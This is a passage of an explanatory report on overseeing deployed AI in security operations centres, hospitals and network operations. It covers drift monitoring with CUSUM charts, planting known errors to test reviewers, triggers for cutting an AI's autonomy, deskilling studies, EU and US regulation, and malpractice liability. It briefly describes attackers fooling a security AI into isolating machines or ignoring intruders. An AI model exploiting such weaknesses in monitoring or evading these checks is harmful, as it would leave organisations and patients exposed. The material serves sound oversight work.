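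Defenders also have to change their systems often. CrowdStrike designed its content updates to keep up with new threats quickly, and each one made part of the company's track record less relevant. Releasing updates in stages leaves most customers without the new protection for longer. With three two-hour waits, the last customers would get the update after six hours, which is longer than the fastest AI attack took in the UK AI Security Institute's test. An urgent update might justify waits of only a few minutes, which would still reveal a fault that crashes computers immediately.

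A SOC can make its record more relevant by giving recent cases more weight, but this loosens the upper bound on the AI's error rate. If analysts thoroughly check 100 of the AI's closures each month and find no mistakes, a full year of checks gives an upper bound of 0.25%, while the last three months give 1%. The looser bound may better reflect the AI's current error rate if attackers' methods have changed since the spring. The SOC should also have skilled testers attack the AI regularly, and reduce its autonomy when they find a working attack, even if no real attacker has used it yet.

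What an attacker gains by fooling the AI also matters. In the laptop example, tricking it into isolating a healthy machine costs the company 200 dollars, while tricking it into ignoring an intruder costs 20,000. The AI can therefore earn the authority to isolate laptops much sooner than the authority to close alerts. But an attacker could trigger hundreds of false alarms to shut down an office, so the SOC should cap the number of laptops the AI can isolate without approval. A cap of 20 an hour would limit the company's losses from such an attack to 4,000 dollars an hour.

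## Testing reviewers and systems after deployment

An AI system can become less accurate after it has been given autonomy, and the people checking it can become less careful or less skilled. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 1.5% of all cases end in an uncaught error. That share doubles to 3% if the AI's error rate rises to 10%, or if the AI stays the same and the reviewers' catch rate falls to 40%. An organisation that counts only uncaught errors can't tell which has happened, and might replace a sound model when the problem is that its reviewers have too many cases.

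### Why a system's accuracy changes

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy caused by changes in its inputs, its setting or the model itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists things that can cause drift in a medical model nobody has modified, including changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and the data that other systems supply. For example, a laboratory might start reporting a blood test in different units. In a SOC, the company's move to a new email provider could make ordinary logins unlike those the AI has processed before.

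Suppliers also update their models, and if the AI runs on the supplier's computers, the customer may not notice. A version that is better on average may still be worse on a particular customer's cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals treat every update as a controlled change, with validation criteria set beforehand, documented approval and a way to suspend the system or restore the old version.

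An organisation can look for updates the supplier hasn't announced by running the same 200 old cases through the AI every night. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the organisation first needs to know how much the answers normally vary. A larger change suggests that the supplier has altered something. The organisation also has to check recent cases, because a fixed set of old ones can't reveal new kinds of patients or attacks.

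It also helps to measure accuracy at launch, because a single test after deployment can't show whether a hospital's model has deteriorated or never worked well there. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an independent test of a sepsis model that hospitals were already using. The review's figures imply that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

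### A monitoring chart, step by step

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small signs of deterioration until they are unlikely to be due to chance. A security operations center whose AI was wrong in 5% of cases at launch could use one to detect quickly if that rate doubles.

1. Each month, experts investigate a random 100 of the AI's cases without seeing its answers, then count its errors.
2. The SOC subtracts 7 from the count. This is roughly midway between the 5 errors it expects now and the 10 it would expect if the rate doubled.
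3. It adds the result to last month's total. If the new total is negative, it becomes zero, so that several good months can't hide a later decline.
4. If the total reaches 6, the SOC investigates.

With $x_t$ errors in month $t$, the running total is

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+x_t-7)$$

Here is an invented example.

| Month | Errors in 100 cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 |
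| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 |

No single month is alarming, because an AI with a 5% error rate will sometimes make nine or ten errors in 100 cases. Three such months in a row are much less likely, and the total passes the limit in month 6.

If the error rate stays at 5%, this chart raises a false alarm about once every 19 years. If the rate doubles, the chart takes an average of 2.6 months to reach its limit. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm at 12 errors in one month, gives about as many false alarms but takes an average of 3.4 months to detect the doubling.

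The SOC could run a separate chart for each type of attack, since an AI can get worse at one type while its overall accuracy barely changes. But each chart needs its own 100 audited cases a month, and 20 charts would raise about one false alarm a year in total. When a chart reaches its limit, the SOC should first check whether the month's cases were unusually hard or the auditors had become stricter.

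An AI can also have a steady error rate without doing any good. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends separately tracking patient outcomes, such as whether fewer patients return to hospital.

### Late answers and cases that nobody reads

The chart can detect a rise in errors only after the right answers arrive. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 1,000 scans a month and its error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, adding 50 errors a month. If the hospital learns the right answers a year after each scan, the chart will take about 14.6 months to signal the change, and by then the AI will have made about 730 additional errors.

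Experts can shorten the delay by rereading a sample of scans now, although they may miss the same faint tumours as the AI. A hospital can also watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as more missing data or a change in how often doctors override the AI. Override rates are hard to interpret alone, because they may rise when the AI gets worse or doctors become more sceptical, and may fall when doctors stop checking. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, treats it as an open question which measures should trigger action and how to audit a model when right answers are late or scarce.

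If nobody checks an AI's decision, the organisation using it may never learn whether it was right. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a design for prostate scans in which the AI's answer becomes the final diagnosis whenever it confidently rules out significant cancer. Radiologists read only the other scans. If the hospital audited only the scans that radiologists read, it would find the AI's false alarms but not the cancers the AI missed in the scans it cleared.

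Organisations therefore have to sample cleared cases as well, and they need large samples because misses are rare. Suppose a SOC's AI clears 9,500 alerts a month, and 19 of them (0.2%) are real threats. A random sample of 100 cleared alerts has an 18% chance of including any of the 19. The SOC would have to check about 1,500 to have a 95% chance.

A security team could find more threats per hour by concentrating on the alerts that the AI cleared with the least confidence. If it checked 100 of the 500 least confident clearances and found three threats, it could estimate that there were about 15 among all 500. It would still have to sample the rest, because an AI can be confidently wrong. Even if the team checked 100 of the other 9,000 clearances and found no threats, the AI could still have missed as many as 270 among them.

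### Planting known mistakes

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose a hospital mixes 50 old scans with wrong AI labels into its radiologists' work over several months, and the radiologists catch 35. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If the AI errs in 5% of real cases, the share of all cases that pass as uncaught errors is

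$$0.05\times(1-0.70)=0.015$$

or 1.5%. That would be 150 in every 10,000 cases, and the uncertainty in the catch rate alone allows anything from about 95 to 220.

Fifty seeded errors can give a rough catch rate for a team, but a difference of less than about 18 percentage points between two rounds of 50 could easily be chance. If ten radiologists split the 50 scans, each sees five, which is far too few to judge anyone's performance.

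The hospital should calculate separate catch rates for false alarms and misses, because reviewers may be much worse at catching one than the other, as in Bono's phishing trial. It should also measure how often radiologists reject correct advice, since a radiologist who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

The measured catch rate is accurate only if the planted mistakes are as hard to catch as real ones. The best mistakes to plant are the AI's own past errors that auditors have found. Mistakes that staff invent may be too obvious, which would inflate the catch rate.

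Too many seeded errors can also distort the result, because people are better at finding things that turn up often. If the AI already gets 50 of 1,000 real cases wrong, adding 50 seeded errors would raise the share of wrong advice from 5% to about 9.5%. Adding the same 50 errors to 10,000 real cases with the same 5% error rate would raise it only to about 5.5%.

Reviewers may learn to recognise a seeded test case from an old date, a missing patient history or an unfamiliar file name. They will then check test cases more carefully than real ones. The hospital can occasionally ask reviewers to guess which cases were tests. If they guess much better than chance, the hospital should make the test cases look more like real ones. It can also compare the share of planted errors that reviewers catch with the share of real AI errors they catch, using cases that auditors have reread to measure the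 second figure.

A hospital that tests radiologists with deliberately wrong AI advice should never attach that advice to a current patient's scan, because the mistake could affect treatment. It can use an old scan under a fictitious name, stop the report before it enters any medical record and tell the radiologist the correct answer straight afterwards. Test cases still take time from real patients, so they shouldn't enter an emergency queue. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when, and that the hospital will use the results to improve the work, not to punish individuals. Reviewers who fear punishment have a reason to reject good advice.

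Airport security has long used a version of this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately if they miss one. In Britain's NHS breast screening programme, readers regularly judge sets of difficult mammograms with known answers under a scheme called PERFORMS. Readers know they are being tested, so the results show how well they can read mammograms when they are trying, but not how carefully they read them late in a normal working day.

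### What a decision log has to record

Audits and seeded errors are easier to interpret if the organisation logs the reviewer's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. In each of the two invented examples below, an email later turned out to be malicious.

| | First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | Malicious | Safe | Safe |
| Email B | Safe | Safe | Safe |

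As with the reliance ratios, only the analyst's first judgement distinguishes the two cases. The analyst was right at first about email A but then changed the answer, whereas they missed the threat in email B from the start.

If a log omits the AI's advice, nobody can later tell whether the AI led an analyst to change an assessment from malicious to safe. Without the final decision, the log can't show whether a mistaken change had any effect.

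Asking reviewers to judge every case before seeing the AI's answer could use up much of the time that AI saves. Software could instead ask for this first judgement on a random 5% of cases, so an analyst who handles 400 emails a week would record 20. Judging first may change how people use the advice, so the error rate on the other 95% of cases could be somewhat different.

The log should also record the model's version, the confidence score and explanation shown to the reviewer, and the time the reviewer took. If errors increase in March, the organisation can then check whether the model was updated that month or reviewers began spending half as long on each case.

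### Tests for hospitals, SOCs and network operators

| | Checking the AI | Checking the reviewers | What the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Second reads of a random sample, including scans the AI cleared | Old scans with wrong AI labels | Cancers that no reader can see yet |
| SOC | Replays of known attacks | False all-clears placed in analysts' queues | Attacks unlike any in the set |
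| Network operations centre (NOC) | The share of AI changes that have to be reversed | Fault drills with a wrong AI diagnosis | Faults that appear only under heavy load |

When an NHS trust introduced an AI system that detects fractures, it studied the cases on which clinicians and the AI disagreed. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* reports that the trust also tested changes to the process in repeated short cycles, then turned the problems it found into a checklist for later AI projects. A hospital that studies disagreements still needs second reads of randomly selected images to find fractures that both the clinician and the AI missed.

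A SOC can replay the records of 50 known attacks with the names, addresses and times changed. If the AI used to flag 48 of them and now flags 40, either the model or its data has changed. It can then place some of the AI's wrong all-clears in the analysts' queue to see who questions them. One person outside the team needs to know about the test, so nobody shuts down a real server because of it. The SOC also has to keep adding new attacks, partly because a supplier could tune its product to a fixed set.

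In a network operations center (NOC), a reversed change is a quick sign of a mistake. If engineers or automatic checks reverse 8 of an AI's 400 changes within a day, its rollback rate is 2%. The rate misses faults that nobody has noticed, and it can fall because engineers have stopped looking. Drills reveal some of these problems. On a test network, the operator could disconnect a link, show engineers an AI diagnosis that names the wrong router, and time how long they take to find the real fault. The operator could also disconnect one of two parallel links on the live network during a quiet period to check that the other can carry the traffic.

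These SOC and NOC tests are illustrations of how the method would work, and their numbers are invented.

### How much monitoring hospitals do

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of deployed clinical AI systems. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after deployment.

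Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". The review can't support that, because a hospital may oversee its AI without describing how in a research paper, especially one that it wrote soon after launch. The review also covers only 12 studies. Even if 22% of all such studies described a formal mechanism, a sample of 12 would include none that did about one time in 20. Yesil doesn't name the review's authors or journal, which makes it hard to check what counted as formal.

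American hospitals report much more monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey for the US government's health technology office. The figures below are for the 1,587 hospitals that in 2024 used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating.

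| | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Evaluated or monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| All or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Didn't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |

Checks on all or most models had become more common since 2023, when the figures were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The hospitals that didn't know whether anyone monitored their AI are worrying, because the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health technology. If that person doesn't know, a doctor who suspects a fault may not know whom to tell.

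The survey and the review can both be right, because a hospital could answer yes if its technology staff look at an accuracy report once a year and doctors have no formal role. The survey didn't establish how good the monitoring was. Only about half the hospitals responded, and those that did may have been better organised than the rest, although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to reduce this problem.

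Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. They most often used it to write notes from recordings of appointments. A note may be accurate except for one wrong dose, so auditors have to decide which mistakes matter before they can calculate an error rate.

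Patient complaints are unlikely to fill the gaps in monitoring. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, points out that patients usually can't see the AI tools used in their care, which makes it harder for them to report mistakes. It argues that health systems need to look for problems themselves.

### Whether experts lose skill

The survey's questions about accuracy and bias concern the models. A hospital also needs to know whether its doctors can still do the work without AI, because they are the fallback if it fails and the main check on it while it runs.

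*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

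The doctors were also very experienced. The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One possible explanation is that doctors who get used to the AI highlighting growths search less actively, and keep that habit when the AI is off. In a reply to the study in the same journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite earlier research on automation bias.

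However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between the two periods, such as in workload, patients or assisting staff, could have caused some or all of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

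The researchers were surprised that detection fell more in centres where it had started higher. Chance would tend to produce this pattern too. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period probably had some luck, and its rate will usually be closer to average in the next period even if nothing has changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted how often 13 doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors used AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it.

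| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the periods before and after AI for either group.

This is useful counter-evidence, but it doesn't rule out the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI also did not significantly change their detection while it was on, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last period, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

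The two studies also measured different things. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which much of AI's benefit came from finding adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors lose skill mainly at finding those, the Norwegian measure would barely show the loss. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian trial compared the same doctors at different times, without a separate group that never used AI.

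A hospital would struggle to measure whether its own doctors' unaided skill had fallen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before introducing AI and another 820 afterwards. The second set would mean withholding AI from patients who might benefit from it. Testing doctors on recorded procedures with known answers would be quicker and would put no patient at risk, although spotting a growth on video is only part of the skill. A security or network operations centre could test unaided skill more easily, by switching the AI off and giving staff old alerts or simulated faults to work through.

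### When to reduce autonomy, and who decides

Monitoring protects people only if a bad result changes what the AI may do. Before launch, an organisation should choose which results will trigger restrictions, because a system is harder to cut back once staff and budgets depend on it. These triggers would be reasonable for an AI that isolates laptops.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| The CUSUM chart reaches its limit | An analyst approves every isolation until the SOC finds the cause |
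| One wrong isolation does serious harm | The AI stops isolating that type of device immediately |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | The SOC restores the old version, or runs the new one without letting it act |
| Analysts catch fewer than half of the seeded errors | The SOC shortens their queues and adds a second reviewer for the riskiest cases |
| Audits or logs stop | An analyst approves every isolation until they resume |

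The response to a low catch rate differs from the others because the AI's performance may not have changed. Requiring approval of every action would send more cases to analysts who are already missing errors. In the physicians' heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed that the AI was failing, so the triggers also shouldn't depend on reviewers reporting a failure.

A chart can reach its limit by chance, and a full shutdown can cause problems too, so it makes sense to add review first. The SOC can reverse the added review within days if the audit finds nothing wrong. Serious harm justifies stopping the system before investigating.

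Someone on duty must have the authority to reduce the AI's autonomy at any hour, without asking the supplier or waiting for a committee. In the American survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several groups may notice more problems, but each may expect another to act. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls the resulting gap an "accountability vacuum" and proposes assigning responsibility for each stage of a system's life, including monitoring and investigating incidents. Restoring autonomy is less urgent, so it can wait until one named manager confirms that the system has passed the relevant tests again.

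The organisation also needs enough people to do the work in the meantime. If an AI handles 10,000 alerts a month and an analyst needs two minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 333 hours, or roughly two additional full-time analysts. If a breast screening programme had cut its readings by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, and reduced its staff to match, it would need to do 79% more readings to go back to having two radiologists read every mammogram.

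Most organisations won't keep that many people in reserve, so they need a plan for doing less. A screening programme could postpone routine appointments and give priority to women at higher risk. A SOC could go back to its older detection rules and have analysts review only alerts about threats that could do the most damage. A network operator could freeze non-urgent changes and have engineers make urgent ones by hand. The engineers would need a way to reach the equipment without relying on the network itself, something Rogers lacked during its 2022 outage.

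The simplest way to test a fallback plan is to switch the AI off for a scheduled shift, with extra staff standing by. If the team cannot keep up with the queue, the organisation can hire more people, simplify the fallback or give the AI less to do, then repeat the drill.

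## Legal duties and liability

Regulators increasingly require organisations to give reviewers the means to overrule an AI. Courts decide who pays when a reviewer wrongly accepts or rejects the AI's advice, and fear of a lawsuit can discourage reviewers from overruling it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

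- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) say in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals can't meet this duty without training their staff. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready for the Act.

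Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. An AI that clears prostate scans without a radiologist, like the one Shojaei and colleagues analysed, could in principle comply if people can monitor it, intervene and stop it. Shojaei and colleagues found that the Act's requirements for human oversight go well beyond existing medical-device law, but that guidance on how to meet them is limited.

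The articles also set no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. A hospital could train its radiologists, give them authority to overrule the AI and keep every log, yet have reviewers who miss half of the AI's mistakes. Inserting known errors into the cases they review would reveal this, but the Act doesn't explicitly require such a test.

### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

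The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Most diagnostic AI qualifies this way, because medical devices above the lowest risk class generally need such an assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the AI Act.

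| System | Likely status | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that marks tumours on scans | High-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk, because Annex III lists this use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that reroutes telecom traffic | High-risk only if it counts as a safety component | 2 December 2027 if so |
| AI that isolates laptops during an attack | Not high-risk if its only purpose is cybersecurity | No date |

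The status of network automation is the hardest to settle. Annex III covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes these as components that protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An AI that directs network traffic seems not to fit this description, because it helps run the network.

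But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, says that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make something a safety component. On that reading, an AI might qualify if it could cause an outage like the Rogers one, which left many people unable to reach 9-1-1. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's summary, describes the route to high-risk status for infrastructure as narrow, so most network automation may fall outside it.

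Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so Articles 14 and 26 would not normally apply to an AI that isolates laptops or closes alerts. Keeping a person involved does not exempt a system. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, under the draft guidelines a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk.

The dates in the table come from amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Most of the duties would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management was ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Suppliers who follow such a standard can presume that they comply with the matching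 part of the Act, but there is no standard for human oversight yet.

McCann FitzGerald says that infrastructure AI in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. However, systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator could therefore keep using an older system without meeting the Act's duties, even if the system's accuracy drifts.

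### When oversight is only nominal

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) offers a practical way to tell real oversight from a formality, though it doesn't interpret the law. It draws on research that sets out four conditions: reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job, such as wanting to prevent harm.

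Public employment advisers in Poland could officially override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups that determined how much help they received. But the advisers lacked this authority in practice, because they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

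Well-meaning overseers can also put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to do this, and were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones.

When reviewers rely heavily on an AI's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the organisation treat the system as if it were deciding alone. A SOC could not then describe several hundred hurried approvals as human decisions. However, meeting the four conditions does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors, as the phishing trial at Microsoft suggests.

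### American rules on advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
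- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

An AI that draws a box on a chest scan is a medical device, however well it explains its output. One that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's record could be exempt if it shows the findings and guidelines behind the suggestion. An app that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption, because no professional checks the advice.

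The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption generally treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, partly because people may accept a single answer more readily than one from a list. Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This makes the fourth condition more important, but that condition concerns only whether doctors can check the software's evidence. Software could display its evidence in full and qualify for the exemption while busy doctors accept its mistakes without checking.

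The rules may change again, as the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk.

### Network changes and security actions

Security teams and network operators have general duties to manage risk, but few rules specify when a person must approve an automated action. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires telecom operators and many other essential businesses to protect their systems. Senior managers must approve the protective measures and can be liable for failures. The directive's list of measures includes incident handling, access control and secure maintenance, but not human approval of an AI's actions. A company could therefore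 let an AI isolate laptops without human approval if its managers can justify the risk.

Britain has a more specific rule for telecom. Under the Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022, one authorised person must propose any significant or manual change to a function critical to the network's security, and another must approve it beforehand. These include functions that could materially affect how a whole network works. An AI agent that designed and applied a major core-router change by itself would be hard to reconcile with this rule, although small automatic adjustments might not count as significant. The rule doesn't set a standard for how carefully the second person must check, so a hurried approval could formally satisfy it.

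Official guidance goes further than the law in some industries. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in several other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety. It wasn't written for office laptops or ordinary routing changes.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules an AI

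Doctors have a more personal stake in the law because patients can sue them. In Bettelheim (2026), *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, experts say there are few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Researchers have therefore used mock juries to study the question.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the main experiment, which Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public judged fictional lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. These are the results for the brain bleed.

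| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. If each participant judged one lawsuit, each group had about 130 people. In groups of that size, the 17-point rise when the AI found the bleed is too large to be due to chance, but the six-point fall when the AI also missed it could be. An AI's false all-clear may therefore give a radiologist little protection unless jurors know that such mistakes happen.

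Participants also judged radiologists less harshly for contradicting the AI when they knew its error rate. A hospital that regularly measures its AI's errors could therefore have useful evidence to offer in court.

These were short fictional cases, whereas a real jury hears competing experts and deliberates together. The radiologist was also wrong in every scenario, so the experiment measured the penalty for wrongly overruling an AI but not for following its false alarm and putting a healthy patient through a biopsy.

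Bernstein told Bettelheim that doctors might practice defensive medicine, ordering extra scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 1,000 AI flags and is right about 990 of them. Ordering a follow-up scan for all 1,000 patients would find the other ten problems and remove the risk of ten lawsuits, but 990 healthy people would have a scan they didn't need. That might be worthwhile if the disease is deadly and the scan is harmless, but fear of a lawsuit pushes the radiologist towards ordering the scan even when the disease is minor and the scan is risky.

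### Reading the scan twice

How a radiologist uses AI can also affect a jury's verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

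Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. That 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI. Judging the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore remove most of the added legal risk of disagreeing with the AI.

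This legal advantage is separate from any medical one. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, and trials have not consistently found that judging first makes doctors more accurate. A hospital might still have doctors judge first for legal reasons, particularly because this also creates a record of their unaided opinion. But radiologists who know that a second reading protects them could rush through it.

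### Does following the AI protect a doctor?

Legal scholars have worried that doctors would reject useful but unusual AI advice because courts favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this concern with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They included the doctors because German courts usually rely on independent medical experts, whereas American courts often leave the decision to a jury.

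Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose she received.

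| Participants and dose | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor went against it |
|---|---|---|
| American public, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American public, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public, nonstandard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors, nonstandard dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In all six comparisons, participants rated the same dose with the same bad result as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant in four of them, but not in the German public's ratings of the nonstandard dose or the German doctors' ratings of the standard dose.

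Tacconelli and colleagues instead compare the ratings for accepting each recommendation with those for rejecting it. Accepting standard advice seemed clearly more reasonable than rejecting it, while accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were rated as equivalent. This equivalence is less certain for the German doctors, because their 95% confidence interval allows a gap of up to 0.75 points in favour of accepting, about as large as their gap for standard advice.

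The results suggest that an AI's agreement can help doctors defend an unusual treatment, in Germany as well as the United States. But the effects were modest, and average ratings were above the middle of the scale even for doctors who went against the AI. The results are also ratings of reasonableness, not verdicts. The data date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

### Who should answer for errors that reviewers can't see?

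The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI and should be able to explain why they followed or departed from its advice. Asking for reasons in both cases is sensible, because a doctor who had to explain only disagreements would find it easier to agree.

Critics say this makes doctors answer for mistakes they had little chance of noticing. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They found that people consistently see doctors as more liable than the AI's supplier, the health system or regulators. The EDPS cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame for a failure much as part of a car absorbs the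 force of a crash.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' group, called in November 2026 for laws to protect doctors when AI harms a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim describes one of its examples, in which an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't verify. The AMA wants suppliers to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits, and it wants hospitals and others that require doctors to use a particular AI to be responsible for the harm that AI causes.

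There are still good reasons to name a responsible person. Someone must have the authority to stop a dangerous recommendation. A doctor who will have to justify a decision may also check it more carefully, although researchers have not properly tested this with AI advice. Patients also need someone to hold to account. In a wrongful death case in Alabama over heart-screening software, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. If the law also protected the doctors and changed nothing else, a family in that position could have no one to sue.

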